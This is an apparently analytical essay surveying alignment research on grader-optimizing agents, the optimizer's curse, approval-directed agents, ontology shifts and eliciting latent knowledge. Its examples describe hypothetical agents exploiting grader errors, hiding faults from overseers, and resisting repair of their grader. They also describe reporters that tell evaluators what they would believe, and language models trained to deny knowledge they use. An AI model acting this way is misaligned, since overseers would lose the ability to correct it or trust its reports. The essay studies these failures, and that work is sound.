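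He grants that no plan can fool a grader that gives a 1 for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way and a 0 for everything else. But its designers had to know that plan already, and people want capable agents so they can get plans they couldn't have written themselves.

The argument doesn't require the agent to prefer plans that exploit the grader's errors. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher and Turner's main critic in this dispute, notes that a high-scoring plan would suit the agent equally well whether or not it produced real diamonds. The agent's search finds errors only because they are one way to get a high score. If the best honest plan already gets the highest score the grader can give, the agent has no reason to prefer a dishonest one.

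Turner argues that wanting high estimates of diamonds is very different from wanting diamonds. He compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one about pink ones and one about white. He expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, because both want diamonds despite preferring different colours. He would not expect diamonds from a superintelligence that wanted high estimates of diamonds, even though its goal sounds closer to "diamonds" than either of theirs, because an estimate is not a diamond.

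Turner's *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* compares two children whose mother wants them to take school seriously. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would *evaluate* as working hard. Suppose she finds the gym teacher attractive and so judges anything that happens in the gym too kindly. The second child then has a reason to discover this and spend his days in the gym.

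The same contrast applies to a person's judgment of her own plans. A woman who wants to have fun on Saturday imagines a hike and a film and picks whichever she expects to enjoy more. She uses her sense of what seems fun to choose, but she isn't trying to maximize how fun a plan seems. A woman who wanted the plan that *seems* most fun might drink three glasses of wine before considering her options, since everything would then seem like a good idea. Turner counts only the second woman as a grader-optimizer.

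### Telling the agents apart

Suppose a fault in the trust's program makes it give full marks to plastic trees. An agent that wants the forest, and knows that plastic trees aren't part of one, should respond differently from an agent that wants the program's verdict.

| What happens | Agent that wants the forest | Agent that wants the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It learns of the fault | Keeps planting real trees, and reports the fault if that will help them | Plants plastic if that is easier, and keeps quiet |
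| The trust offers to repair the program | Welcomes the repair if it expects better decisions to follow | Resists if the repair would cost it marks |
| It can act without submitting a plan | Does so if the program would reject a plan that saves trees | Submits the plan, because it gets no mark otherwise |
| Loggers forge photographs so that the program will pass a felling plan | Exposes the forgery | Accepts the forgery and the mark |

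These predictions depend on which verdict the agent wants. An agent might want high marks from the program as it stands today, whatever the trust does to it later. A repair wouldn't lower those marks, so the agent would resist the repair only if the repaired program could stop the agent from carrying out its favourite plan. An agent that wants a *hypothetical* verdict, like Einstein's, doesn't need to submit anything.

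The last row also changes if the loggers forge the mark instead of the photographs. Wanting a verdict doesn't in itself make an agent easy to fool, since an agent that wants the program's real verdict has as much reason to investigate a fake mark as an agent that wants the forest has to investigate fake trees.

In the third row, the agent that wants the forest is the one that bypasses its overseers, so wanting the forest is not always the safer motive.

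Most of the time the trust would see no difference between the two agents. If the program gives higher marks to plans that leave more living trees, across all the plans the agents can think of, both will choose the same plans. They will also do so if neither has noticed the fault. An agent that wants the forest may also seek high marks because the trust switches off agents with low ones, so high marks alone are weak evidence of what an agent wants. The trust learns more from what an agent does when it knows that the marks don't match the number of living trees and believes that nobody is watching.

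### The best of a thousand plans

The damage from a grader's errors depends on how hard the agent searches and how large the errors can get. Suppose each plan has a true value $T$ and the grader gives it a score $S=T+E$, where the error $E$ is independent of $T$. Both $T$ and $E$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent considers 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score.

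The best plan available has a true value of about 3.24 on average, since that is the average for the largest of 1,000 draws from this bell curve. The marks have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the winning mark averages $3.24\times\sqrt 2$, or about 4.6. $T$ and $E$ follow the same distribution and contribute to the mark in the same way, so each supplies half of this on average, and the winning plan is worth about 2.3.

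| Plans considered | Winning mark | True value of the winner | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

This is the *optimizer's curse*. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. The curse is mild here because the agent gets about 70 per cent of the best available value, and a wider search still finds better plans.

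The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but falls off very slowly. The largest of 1,000 errors then exceeds 450 about half the time, while true values rarely exceed 4. The plan with the largest error almost always gets the highest mark, and its true value averages close to 0, the same as for a plan picked at random. Searching a million plans would raise the highest mark further without improving the outcome.

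Turner's pessimism makes most sense as a claim that a real grader's errors are of this kind once the agent can propose any plan. A forester's errors are closer to the bell curve when she misjudges how fast oaks grow, but a plan that contains a brilliant and fraudulent argument could make her wrong by any amount. A designer can't infer which kind of error to expect just from knowing that the grader is imperfect, and would have to find out.

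Turner's essay describes a partial remedy. An agent that knows how unreliable its estimates are can shrink them. In the bell-curve example it should halve every mark, which corrects its expectations but doesn't change its choice, since the same plan still has the highest mark. Shrinking helps more when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a firebreak gets a mark of 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and a scheme to breed fireproof moss gets 4.5 with an error variance of 4. Here the agent should divide each mark by one plus its error variance, which gives 2.4 for the firebreak and 0.9 for the moss. But if it underestimates the moss's error variance as 0.5, it will value the moss at 3 and choose it. A wide enough search will find plans like this one, whose reliability the agent has overrated.

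### What wanting the forest adds

An agent that wants the forest also ranks plans by a fallible estimate, in its case an estimate of living trees. The plan it ranks highest will therefore also tend to be one it has overestimated.

The agent that wants trees has an advantage because it has a reason to look for the error. In the bell-curve example, suppose it could get a second, independent estimate of every plan and average the two. The error variance would fall to 0.5, and the true value of the winning plan would rise from 2.3 to about 2.6. With four estimates it would rise to 2.9. The agent would therefore use some of its resources to get those estimates. An agent that wants the first program's mark has no use for them, because it already knows that mark.

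The agent can also think about how it searches. A comment on Turner's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* suggests that a planner goes wrong because it considers what would happen if it carried out a plan, but never what would happen if it generated plans by a certain method. An agent that considered the method would foresee that scoring every possible plan and picking the winner would lead it to choose a plan that fools it, so it would search some other way. Turner expects reflective agents to do this for the same reason people do. A person choosing among three research projects may reject the best one because she considers it while in a bad mood, but she doesn't go looking for the thought most likely to deceive her.

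In Turner's rough code sketch, such an agent starts with no plan, considers five changes at a time, and accepts a change if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. The sketch still compares scores, and Steven Byrnes replied to Turner that it is almost a tautology that people do what they find motivating. The difference is whether they are also trying to get the motivation itself. This fits the two scores defined above. If the grader is the agent's own present judgment, with access to everything the agent knows, $g(d(a))$ equals $V_{\text{state}}(a)$, and both agents choose the same plan. Turner's argument is most convincing when the grader is separate from the agent and knows less than it does. If the grader is part of the agent, whether the argument holds depends on how the agent searches.

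Several people doubt that careful searching will last. In *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, a sceptic said that every realistic reinforcement-learning design they could think of that might scale to a strong general AI would search for inputs that fool its own value function. A commenter on Turner's essay thinks Turner has described a young mind, which has many separate habits of valuing, called *shards*, and acts on whichever ones the situation triggers. The commenter expects that as this mind matures, it will study its habits, work out what they are for, and combine them into one explicit goal. It will then pursue that goal as hard as it can, and the curse will return. A defender replied that the habits themselves would steer this process, and that few children who start out wanting to be good friends abandon that value when they take up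 moral philosophy.

Turner also imagines Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objecting that becoming smarter looks a lot like considering more options. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become smarter in a way that makes it fool itself. This assumes that the agent can foresee the danger. In one reader's example, the hard-working child asks a friend to operate on his brain to stop him from getting distracted, and the child dies. Turner agreed that the child could make such a mistake, and claimed only that the child wouldn't be searching for mistakes.

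Even a perfectly cautious agent will look only for what it counts as errors, so if its concept of a tree includes plastic trees, it won't correct that. Byrnes made a similar objection to Turner. If a person tries to make an AI want diamonds and its concept of a diamond ends up slightly different from hers, she will think the AI has found a loophole, while the AI will think it has found an excellent way to make diamonds. Byrnes thinks this conflict remains and that Turner has only left the person out of the account.

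### Whether wants are easier to instill than graders are to build

Shah develops this into a general reply to Turner, who compares a verdict agent whose grader has flaws with a diamond-loving agent whose love of diamonds was instilled correctly. But a trainer has to instill that love. Suppose that during training the AI holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and the trainer rewards it because she thinks the diamonds are real. She has then strengthened a desire for pictures of diamonds. To avoid this she has to judge the AI's behaviour accurately, and if she can do that, she already has a good grader. Shah thinks both designs depend on solving the same problem of evaluating what a capable AI proposes.

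He calls his own argument loose and says it has a gap, because a grader 80 per cent of the way to perfect might be good enough to instill the right desire, while an agent that aims at the grader's verdict might need one more than 99 per cent of the way there. I think the disagreement depends largely on how good the grader has to be in each case. A grader used only in training has to judge the plans of an agent that is still fairly weak. If the grader's verdict is the agent's goal, the grader has to judge every plan the agent ever invents, including those it invents after it has become far cleverer.

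Shah doesn't think the difference is so large. An agent that wants diamonds also has to cope with its own growing intelligence. He compares it to people who become able to edit their own brains, and thinks several of them would destroy themselves through carelessness. A good grader would judge the reasoning behind a plan as well as the finished plan, and would reject any plan that made the AI much smarter without improving the grader to match. If the AI chose a plan because it had found a flaw in the grader, the record of its reasoning might show this.

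One of Turner's defenders accepted much of this but objected to the position it leaves the designer in. If people could read an AI's reasons perfectly, they could catch a verdict agent each time it tried to cheat, but the agent would never want them to succeed, and the arrangement would fail once they stopped checking. They could instead use the same skill during training to give the agent the desire they intended, so that it would have its own reason to behave as intended.

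Shah challenged his opponents to describe a failure of a verdict agent that has no counterpart in an agent with its own values. Turner had described Bill, a man who wants only to believe that he owns diamonds and studies neuroscience to delude himself. Shah answered that training might equally produce an agent that values the *sight* of diamonds and hacks its own brain to get it. He also saw nothing incoherent in Bill's goal. Bill might check carefully that the person enjoying the delusion would still be him, and Bill has gone wrong only by the standards of someone who wanted him to make diamonds.

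Much the same applies to the predictions in the table. An agent that wants the program's verdict will hide the program's fault from the trust, but an agent whose concept of a tree includes plastic ones will also hide that fault if it foresees that the trust would retrain it. The two cases differ only when training has instilled the right desire and the available grader is still imperfect. Turner thinks this combination is likely, since two people can both value doing well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning. Shah agrees that dropping one small part of a desire does little harm, but he worries about a desire for the wrong thing, such as clear quartz.

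Shah also thinks graders have a use that desires can't easily replace. People often don't know what they want an AI to want, for example when they want it to help them work out their own values, or to do some scientific research and nothing else. It is hard to instill a goal that nobody can state, but a person may still be able to judge the AI's proposals. For tasks like these, Shah expects a third kind of design to be best. If he had to choose between the two existing designs, he would pick the agent that aims at the grader's verdict.

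### Approval for each act

An overseer can judge an agent's proposals one step at a time instead of judging whole plans. In the 2010s, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which at each step do what their overseer would approve of. Suppose an agent has ten options at each of twenty steps. A search over complete plans covers $10^{20}$ of them, while an overseer who judges each step sees only 200 options. If she disastrously overrates one option in a thousand, she has about an 18 per cent chance of meeting at least one such option along the way. If she overrates complete plans at the same rate, the wider search is practically certain to find one. Turner agrees that the problem should be mild when there are few actions to choose from. But he counts these agents as grader-optimizers, and he expects the danger to return if a single action can be a three-paragraph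 message, because the number of possible messages is vast.

Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, tries to defend the idea of such agents without relying on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), Christiano's method for training them, which Byrnes thinks won't work. He starts from a parallel that Abram Demski drew. An agent that judges plans by its present utility function has no reason to edit that function, and one that judges them by what its overseer would say now should likewise have no reason to brainwash her.

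Byrnes thinks people already work this way when they act out of pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. The real Hugh would be pleased if the trick worked, but the Hugh whom Alex imagines while planning it is disgusted, and that puts Alex off. He may still do it if other motives outweigh this one. Byrnes traces the feeling to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to think of oneself as someone an admired person would approve of.

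Judging by present approval prevents brainwashing, but the judgment can still be wrong. Alex can still find a lie that his imagined Hugh excuses, as people do when they decide that a lie was really a kindness. He is less likely to do so if Hugh's example has made him value honesty itself, because he then has a reason to distrust convenient excuses. If he wants only his imagined Hugh's approval, he is a grader-optimizer with an unusually lenient grader. Byrnes insists that this kind of pride differs from planning to win future approval, pointing out that some people live up to a virtue even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it.

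Demski raised two problems with building this into a machine. First, a person considers several plans a second, and an AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations, too many for the overseer to make herself. A learned imitation of her has to make them instead, and its answers may differ from hers. Second, the overseer's knowledge limits the agent. An agent inventing new nanotechnology will have ideas she can't understand, and neither she nor a faithful copy of her could say whether she approves of them. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether there is a way past these problems.

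One of his readers worried that if the approval of an agent's imagined judge drifted away from what is good, the agent would get no signal that anything was wrong. Byrnes takes up a related worry in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, as an imagined argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligence might be able to lie with no realistic chance of getting caught, and would then stop picturing it. The optimist answers that people also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom is going to catch them. The pessimist doubts that this lasts without real people who sometimes object, and notes that some people behave very badly once they have unchecked power.

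The optimist hopes that the need for occasional real disapproval comes from a setting in the human brain that a designer could change, while the pessimist suspects a more fundamental cause. Byrnes himself, in a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, says he has strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work in an artificial general intelligence, though he has no proof that it can't.

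## What becomes of the goal when the agent's concepts change

An agent's imagined judge and its concept of a forest are both part of its world-model, which changes as the agent learns. Sometimes the model's basic categories change too. Such a change is called an *ontology shift*, and it can leave a goal without a clear meaning even if nobody has tampered with the goal.

Suppose the forest agent begins with a world-model of trees, streams and fires. After some years it learns to predict the hillside better by modelling how carbon moves between air, wood and soil. Later it models the genomes of everything that grows there, and an even more powerful agent might model particles. None of these models needs a variable for "the forest is standing", which was the input to the agent's utility function. The agent can look for a replacement among its new variables, and several of them have correlated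 with the state of the forest throughout the agent's records.

| Replacement for "the forest is standing" | A plan that scores well |
|---|---|
| Carbon stored on the hillside | Fell the oaks, bury them as charcoal and plant fast-growing spruce |
| Tree genomes preserved | Keep seeds of every tree in a freezer |
| Particles arranged as they are today | Seal the trees in resin so that nothing grows or rots |

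The difficulty remains even when the goal is simpler. The reference article *ontology identification* uses the example of an agent that turns as much matter as possible into diamond. This goal seems precisely defined, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the agent's representation of carbon atoms may also change. If its programmers treated atoms as basic and the agent then discovers nuclear physics, it has to work out which arrangements of protons and neutrons count as carbon atoms.

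An agent whose goal concerns only its readings never has this problem, because the camera produces the same numbers whatever the agent thinks is causing them. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, notes that AIXI avoids the crisis in this way. He finds the solution unsatisfactory, because designers care about what the agent does to its environment and a reward is only a proxy for that. The goal about the world that kept the state agent from putting a photograph in front of its camera also exposes it to ontological crises.

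The crisis is milder if the agent keeps its old concepts alongside the new ones. A botanist who studies the carbon cycle can still recognize a forest. But she may have to decide whether a plantation of cloned spruce counts as a forest, and her old concept may not determine the answer.

### Translating a utility function

De Blanc proposes a way for an agent to carry its utility function from an old model, $O_0$, to a new one, $O_1$. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a reading. The method goes like this:

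1. Find a table $\phi$ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. Find a second table, $\phi^{-1}$, for the opposite direction. It need not be an exact inverse.
2. Check the tables against the effects of actions. Translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the answer back. The result should match the new model's own prediction. Then do the same starting from the old model.
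3. Check the tables against the readings. A state and its translation should lead the agent to expect the same readings.
4. Adjust both tables until the total mismatch is as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc measures mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. Write $T^x$ for the table of moves under action $x$, and $A$ for the table of readings. His verbal description then comes to minimizing

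$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

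De Blanc's program started from random tables and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several solutions, and he reports the best from ten runs. In that solution, the two ends of the new corridor correspond to the two ends of the old one, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle cell is divided almost equally between the old second and third cells. The right end gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, so the agent still goes to the right end.

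The right answer is less intuitive if the agent had wanted to stand one step short of the right end. Using the same table, the fourth of the five cells would get a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth cell, which is still one step short of the end.

The method uses only the two models' predictions, which is a weakness in the forest example. Suppose the old model has one state for a standing forest, while the new one distinguishes living trees from plastic. If both kinds look alike to the camera and the hillside responds to the agent's orders in much the same way, the method will match both new states to the old "standing" state and give both the full score. The translated goal keeps the old concept, including its failure to distinguish living trees from plastic, and the table doesn't record why the trust wanted trees.

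De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It would take too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He leaves open what to do when these change, when time steps differ in length or when the world is continuous. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when they learn that the world differs from what they thought.

### Values that depend on a person's model

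De Blanc's agent has to translate its own goal. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* is about a harder task, in which an AI has to translate the goals of the people it serves without being able to read their world-models.

Suppose an AI tries to learn what a woman wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a country she seldom hears about. She would much prefer the same world without it, but no picture shows the genocide, so she ranks the two worlds about equally. For a few other worlds, the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI may then learn that she prefers unreported genocides to reported ones.

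The AI has learned to satisfy a person's estimate of how good a world is, but she cares about what actually happens. Having the AI describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them would not reliably fix this, because she can't work out all their effects and her model of the world may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into her model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into the world-model of someone living a thousand years ago.

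According to Wentworth, these failures arise because people's values are functions of latent variables in their own models. Such a variable may match nothing in the AI's model, or nothing in the world. A person may also never estimate it, because she only has to consider the things her choices affect. For example, she can care about the happiness of a stranger she will never think about. Even if she tries to estimate the variable, her evidence may not settle the answer. She may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and never find out.

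We can't fill these gaps by watching what she does. Her behaviour depends on her estimates, so we can't learn from it what she would want where those estimates are wrong. We also can't learn how much she values people whom none of her choices affect.

If the AI plans with her model, it inherits her mistakes, but the variables she cares about may not exist in its own model. Wentworth compares the second problem to learning to imitate a program that searches text when the learner has no access to text.

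### Depression and ghosts

In his clarifications of *The Pointers Problem*, Demski separates this mismatch between models from other obstacles to learning what people value. Even if the agent shared their model, people would lack the time and brainpower to apply their values to a whole world, and their choices would be consistent with many different sets of values.

He returns to depression to illustrate the mismatch. Suppose an AI models the separate symptoms and has no variable for the single condition that people have in mind. Its detailed model should make it better at helping, but it could go wrong by adopting the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured. If it adopted people's cruder model instead, it would not help them much.

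Wentworth suggests finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and he would want the AI to recognize this instead of acting on the least bad one. He proposes starting from the people who want help. They can ask whether the AI's estimates reliably track the truth about depression, as they understand it. Agreement with their own estimates isn't enough, since the AI could achieve that by fooling them. Demski points out that people already trust others in this way. They might well accept that a psychiatrist with a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression can judge how depressed they are better than they can.

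This proposal lets the AI use concepts that people lack, but people have to judge when those concepts are better. Demski accepts this consequence. He thinks that if a hidden variable doesn't objectively exist, it is up to people to decide what would count as a more accurate model of it.

The decision is harder when the variable turns out to stand for nothing. Imagine a society whose members try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and who explain honesty, hard work and not killing one's relatives by what the ghosts want. They learn that there are no ghosts. Demski describes three possible reactions:

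- They drop the explanations but keep the values, and go on thinking that lying is wrong.
- They drop every value they had explained by ghosts, and keep only what is left, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- They sort through their values, asking which they would have come to hold anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted.

An AI might correctly predict people's first reaction, but they may not trust that reaction, and may want to think longer or get help from somebody wiser. On Demski's account, the AI shouldn't treat the predicted reaction as a record of what people had valued all along.

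The loss would often be smaller than the example suggests. A father may say he protects his daughter to please the ghosts when he does it because he loves her, and he will keep protecting her after he stops believing in ghosts. Losing one concept does limited damage if an agent's values depend on many, but an agent whose utility function centres on a single concept has no other values to guide it once that concept is lost.

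### What the AI knows and what people would believe

If an AI's concepts come to differ from people's, people would want to be able to ask it what it knows. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and fixes a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's world-model may represent the diamond as gone, even though the footage still shows it.

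Suppose the designers train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions about the vault. They hope for a *direct translator*, which finds what the AI's model contains about the diamond and puts it into words. They may instead get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and says that. The two reporters give the same answer to every training question that people can answer correctly. They disagree about the stolen diamond, and the designers need a true answer in that case.

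Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *honest* if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. They call an agent an *evaluation simulator* if it instead gives the answer that its evaluator considers most probable.

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, then every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator, because an honest agent would lose reward wherever the evaluator is wrong.

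Their main result concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In one of their examples, an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as working or broken. A model trained on her labels could learn to predict whether the code works or whether she would think it works. Either model would match all her training labels, but the two would give different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for her to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce the second model, the simulator, if the method does not favor one agent over another when both are equally capable on the training cases. Demski's bridge classifier had the same problem.

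The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that the simulator is the likely outcome. A training method could still favour honest agents, and Friedl and colleagues suggest trying feedback about what happens inside the network. The theorem also assumes that people and the agent share the same variables, which excludes the case of depression. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model.

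*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under several levels of oversight and telling it which level applies. The hope is that the model learns how what counts as a good answer changes as oversight improves, so that users can later ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. This depends on the model extrapolating to a level of oversight that no one has been able to provide.

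In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model adapted its replies to a female user but denied knowing her sex when asked. The most effective way to expose such secrets was to write the start of the model's answer and let the model finish it.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test for hidden knowledge that doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the model is hiding. The researcher asks a model how probable something is and, in a separate conversation, asks it to choose an action that depends on the same thing. If the actions help predict the truth even after accounting for the stated probabilities, the model has information it didn't report. The forest agent would fail this test if it always put the chance of beetles on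 the northern ridge at 50 per cent but sent a crew there mostly in the years when there were beetles.

The most capable models have so far reported their beliefs fairly well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then checked how much of the inferred belief's predictive performance a single stated probability could match. In the best models, it matched over 90 per cent. Weaker models summarized their beliefs much less well. But these experiments concern facts that people can put into a question, such as a user's sex. They don't test whether a model can report something for which people have no concept.

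### Whether other minds would have the concept

Translation would be much easier if different minds tended to form the same concepts. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many kinds of mind will summarize the world with the same concepts, including ordinary human ones. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away, so a summary can leave them out. The exact positions of the molecules in a gas hardly affect a thermometer across the room, but the temperature of the gas does. A mind that needs to predict the thermometer will therefore learn about temperature, whatever the mind is made of. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that even an alien could notice the pattern people call a tree, because studying one tree tells you about others.

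Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, accepts part of this. In a 2024 exchange with Wentworth, he said he wouldn't be surprised to find the concept of an electron inside an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to differ more from ours when they concern action, and most when they depend on how a mind works internally. For example, people class some things as easy to understand and others as hard, but an AI that never experiences effort may not. He thinks human values and corrigibility are concepts of this reflective kind. If he is right, an AI might share our concept of a tree but not our concept of a beautiful forest.

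Experiments on neural networks provide some evidence. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. Researchers can test this by giving pictures to one network and the matching captions to another, then checking whether pictures with similar representations in the first network have captions with similar representations in the second.

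Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common measures exaggerate the convergence. Longer lists of numbers can look alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so networks with more layers have more chances of a high score. To correct for this, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, measured how similar the networks still appeared, and counted only similarity above that level.

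They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Before the correction, scores on a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the items had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with the model's size. A measure that compares only each item's ten nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

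Later work suggests that the agreement may be broader. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the pattern of relations among items from the exact distances between them. It finds that, after a similar correction, networks agree on the pattern across the whole set of items as well as among neighbours, and that more capable networks generally agree more.

The source of the agreement is less clear. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, with an average score of 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones. So part of the similarity comes from the networks' design. But chance may account for some of the untrained networks' high score, because Gröger and colleagues found that it can inflate the measure the study used.

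Shared training text could explain another part of the convergence. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped words for related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms with dissimilar spellings. We would expect this if models learn which words appear together more readily than which words mean the same thing. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

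These results modestly support the idea that AI systems trained on human pictures and text will have something close to human concepts of ordinary things. They are weaker evidence about a system that learns mainly from its own experiments, or that comes to know far more than people do. They also don't show that two systems draw the same boundary around a concept. Two networks may both place plastic trees next to real ones but differ on whether the plastic ones count as trees, which the forest agent has to decide. Sharing a concept also doesn't give an agent any reason to care about it, so an alien could learn exactly what people mean by "happiness" and have no interest in making anyone happy.

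### Concepts that may rest on a mistake

Better knowledge can also cast doubt on a concept that people and an AI share. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that this may happen to "manipulation" and "empowerment", concepts that people often hope to build into an AI's goals.

His argument starts from the Active Self, the inner chooser that people imagine is the uncaused source of their decisions. On his account, people think someone is empowered when her Active Self can bring about what it wants. They think she has been manipulated when her action traces back to another person's Active Self. If Bob lies to her about what a button does and she presses it, people see the act as Bob's.

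But decisions have causes too, so the chain of causes doesn't stop at any person. The better an AI can predict how someone will respond to each possible remark, the less it needs the idea that the person alone is the source of their choice. Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody asks whether they are letting the rocks choose. If an AI's goal was to avoid manipulating people, its improved model might no longer contain anything that the goal refers to.

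Byrnes has looked for a replacement that would survive a change in the AI's concepts. One proposal compares what a person ends up wanting with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. But telling her a plain fact can also change what she wants, so an AI that avoided all such changes could hardly tell her anything. Another proposal is an AI that informs people without caring what they conclude. But Byrnes wants AI to explain difficult ideas about alignment, and he doubts that it can do this well unless it cares whether the listener understands. An AI that cares about this would be trying to change what she believes, which will often change what she wants too.

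A concept can survive the theory first used to explain it. Chemists once thought heat was a fluid, and they kept the concept of temperature after abandoning that theory. Byrnes considers whether agency might survive in a similar way. Temperature is useful mainly to somebody who can't track every molecule, and agency might likewise be a legitimate concept for observers who can't predict every thought. He replies that this concept might identify agents but wouldn't distinguish counsel from manipulation, since a man brainwashed into making paperclips would still count as an agent.

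One of Byrnes's readers thinks that a sound version of the concept must exist. He argues that a general intelligence breaks a problem into smaller ones, and the part of the mind working on each could often do better at it by taking over the rest of the mind. Since capable minds aren't taken over by their parts, they must have some method of keeping those parts from manipulating one another. Byrnes answered that people keep the larger goal in the back of their minds. For example, someone who needs a dry sweater for the evening won't shrink it in a hot dryer, because she still wants to look nice. The reader replied that people do lose sight of the larger goal, and he admitted that his argument doesn't identify the method.

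Byrnes also notes that people can manage despite mistaken intuitions. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could still calculate a spacecraft's route to it. This doesn't reassure him much, because he would use physics for the calculation and ignore the intuition. An AI that became good at predicting people might likewise plan with its better model and ignore its old concept of manipulation. It could still use the word "manipulation" while gradually steering people towards what it wanted and calling that helpful advice.

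He concludes, though he calls this a guess, that these concepts have no precise version that would be useful for alignment. Even if he is wrong, a designer who relied on one of these concepts would need to know which version the AI would adopt when the everyday idea broke down.

### Reinterpreting a goal or changing it

We could say that an agent that moves from forests to carbon has changed its goal, or that it has found out what the goal was about. Suppose an AI wants to make water and then learns that hydrogen comes in more than one form. Most water contains the light form, while *heavy water* contains deuterium, which has an extra neutron. Different parts of the AI might favour different kinds of water and undo each other's work. The AI might reflect and decide that it wants only one kind, or it might divide its effort between them.

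It can be hard to tell from such an agent's behaviour whether it has learned something about its goal or adopted a new one. Suppose two agents can each fill a 100-litre tank with either ordinary or heavy water. The first is 90 per cent sure that its goal was always about ordinary water, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it was about heavy water. The second has no doubts about its goal, but values a litre of ordinary water at 0.9 and a litre of heavy water at 0.1. Both expect a score of 90 from ordinary water and 10 from heavy water, so both fill the tank with ordinary water.

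The two agents behave differently if someone offers to tell them what the goal meant. With the answer, the uncertain agent could fill the tank with the right kind and score 100, so it would give up as many as 10 litres to get it. The other agent would give up nothing, because it has no question about what its goal means. The uncertain agent also has more reason to avoid steps it can't undo, such as converting the last of the ordinary water. So the distinction between reinterpreting a goal and changing it can matter in practice, if the agent treats the meaning of its goal as something it could be wrong about.

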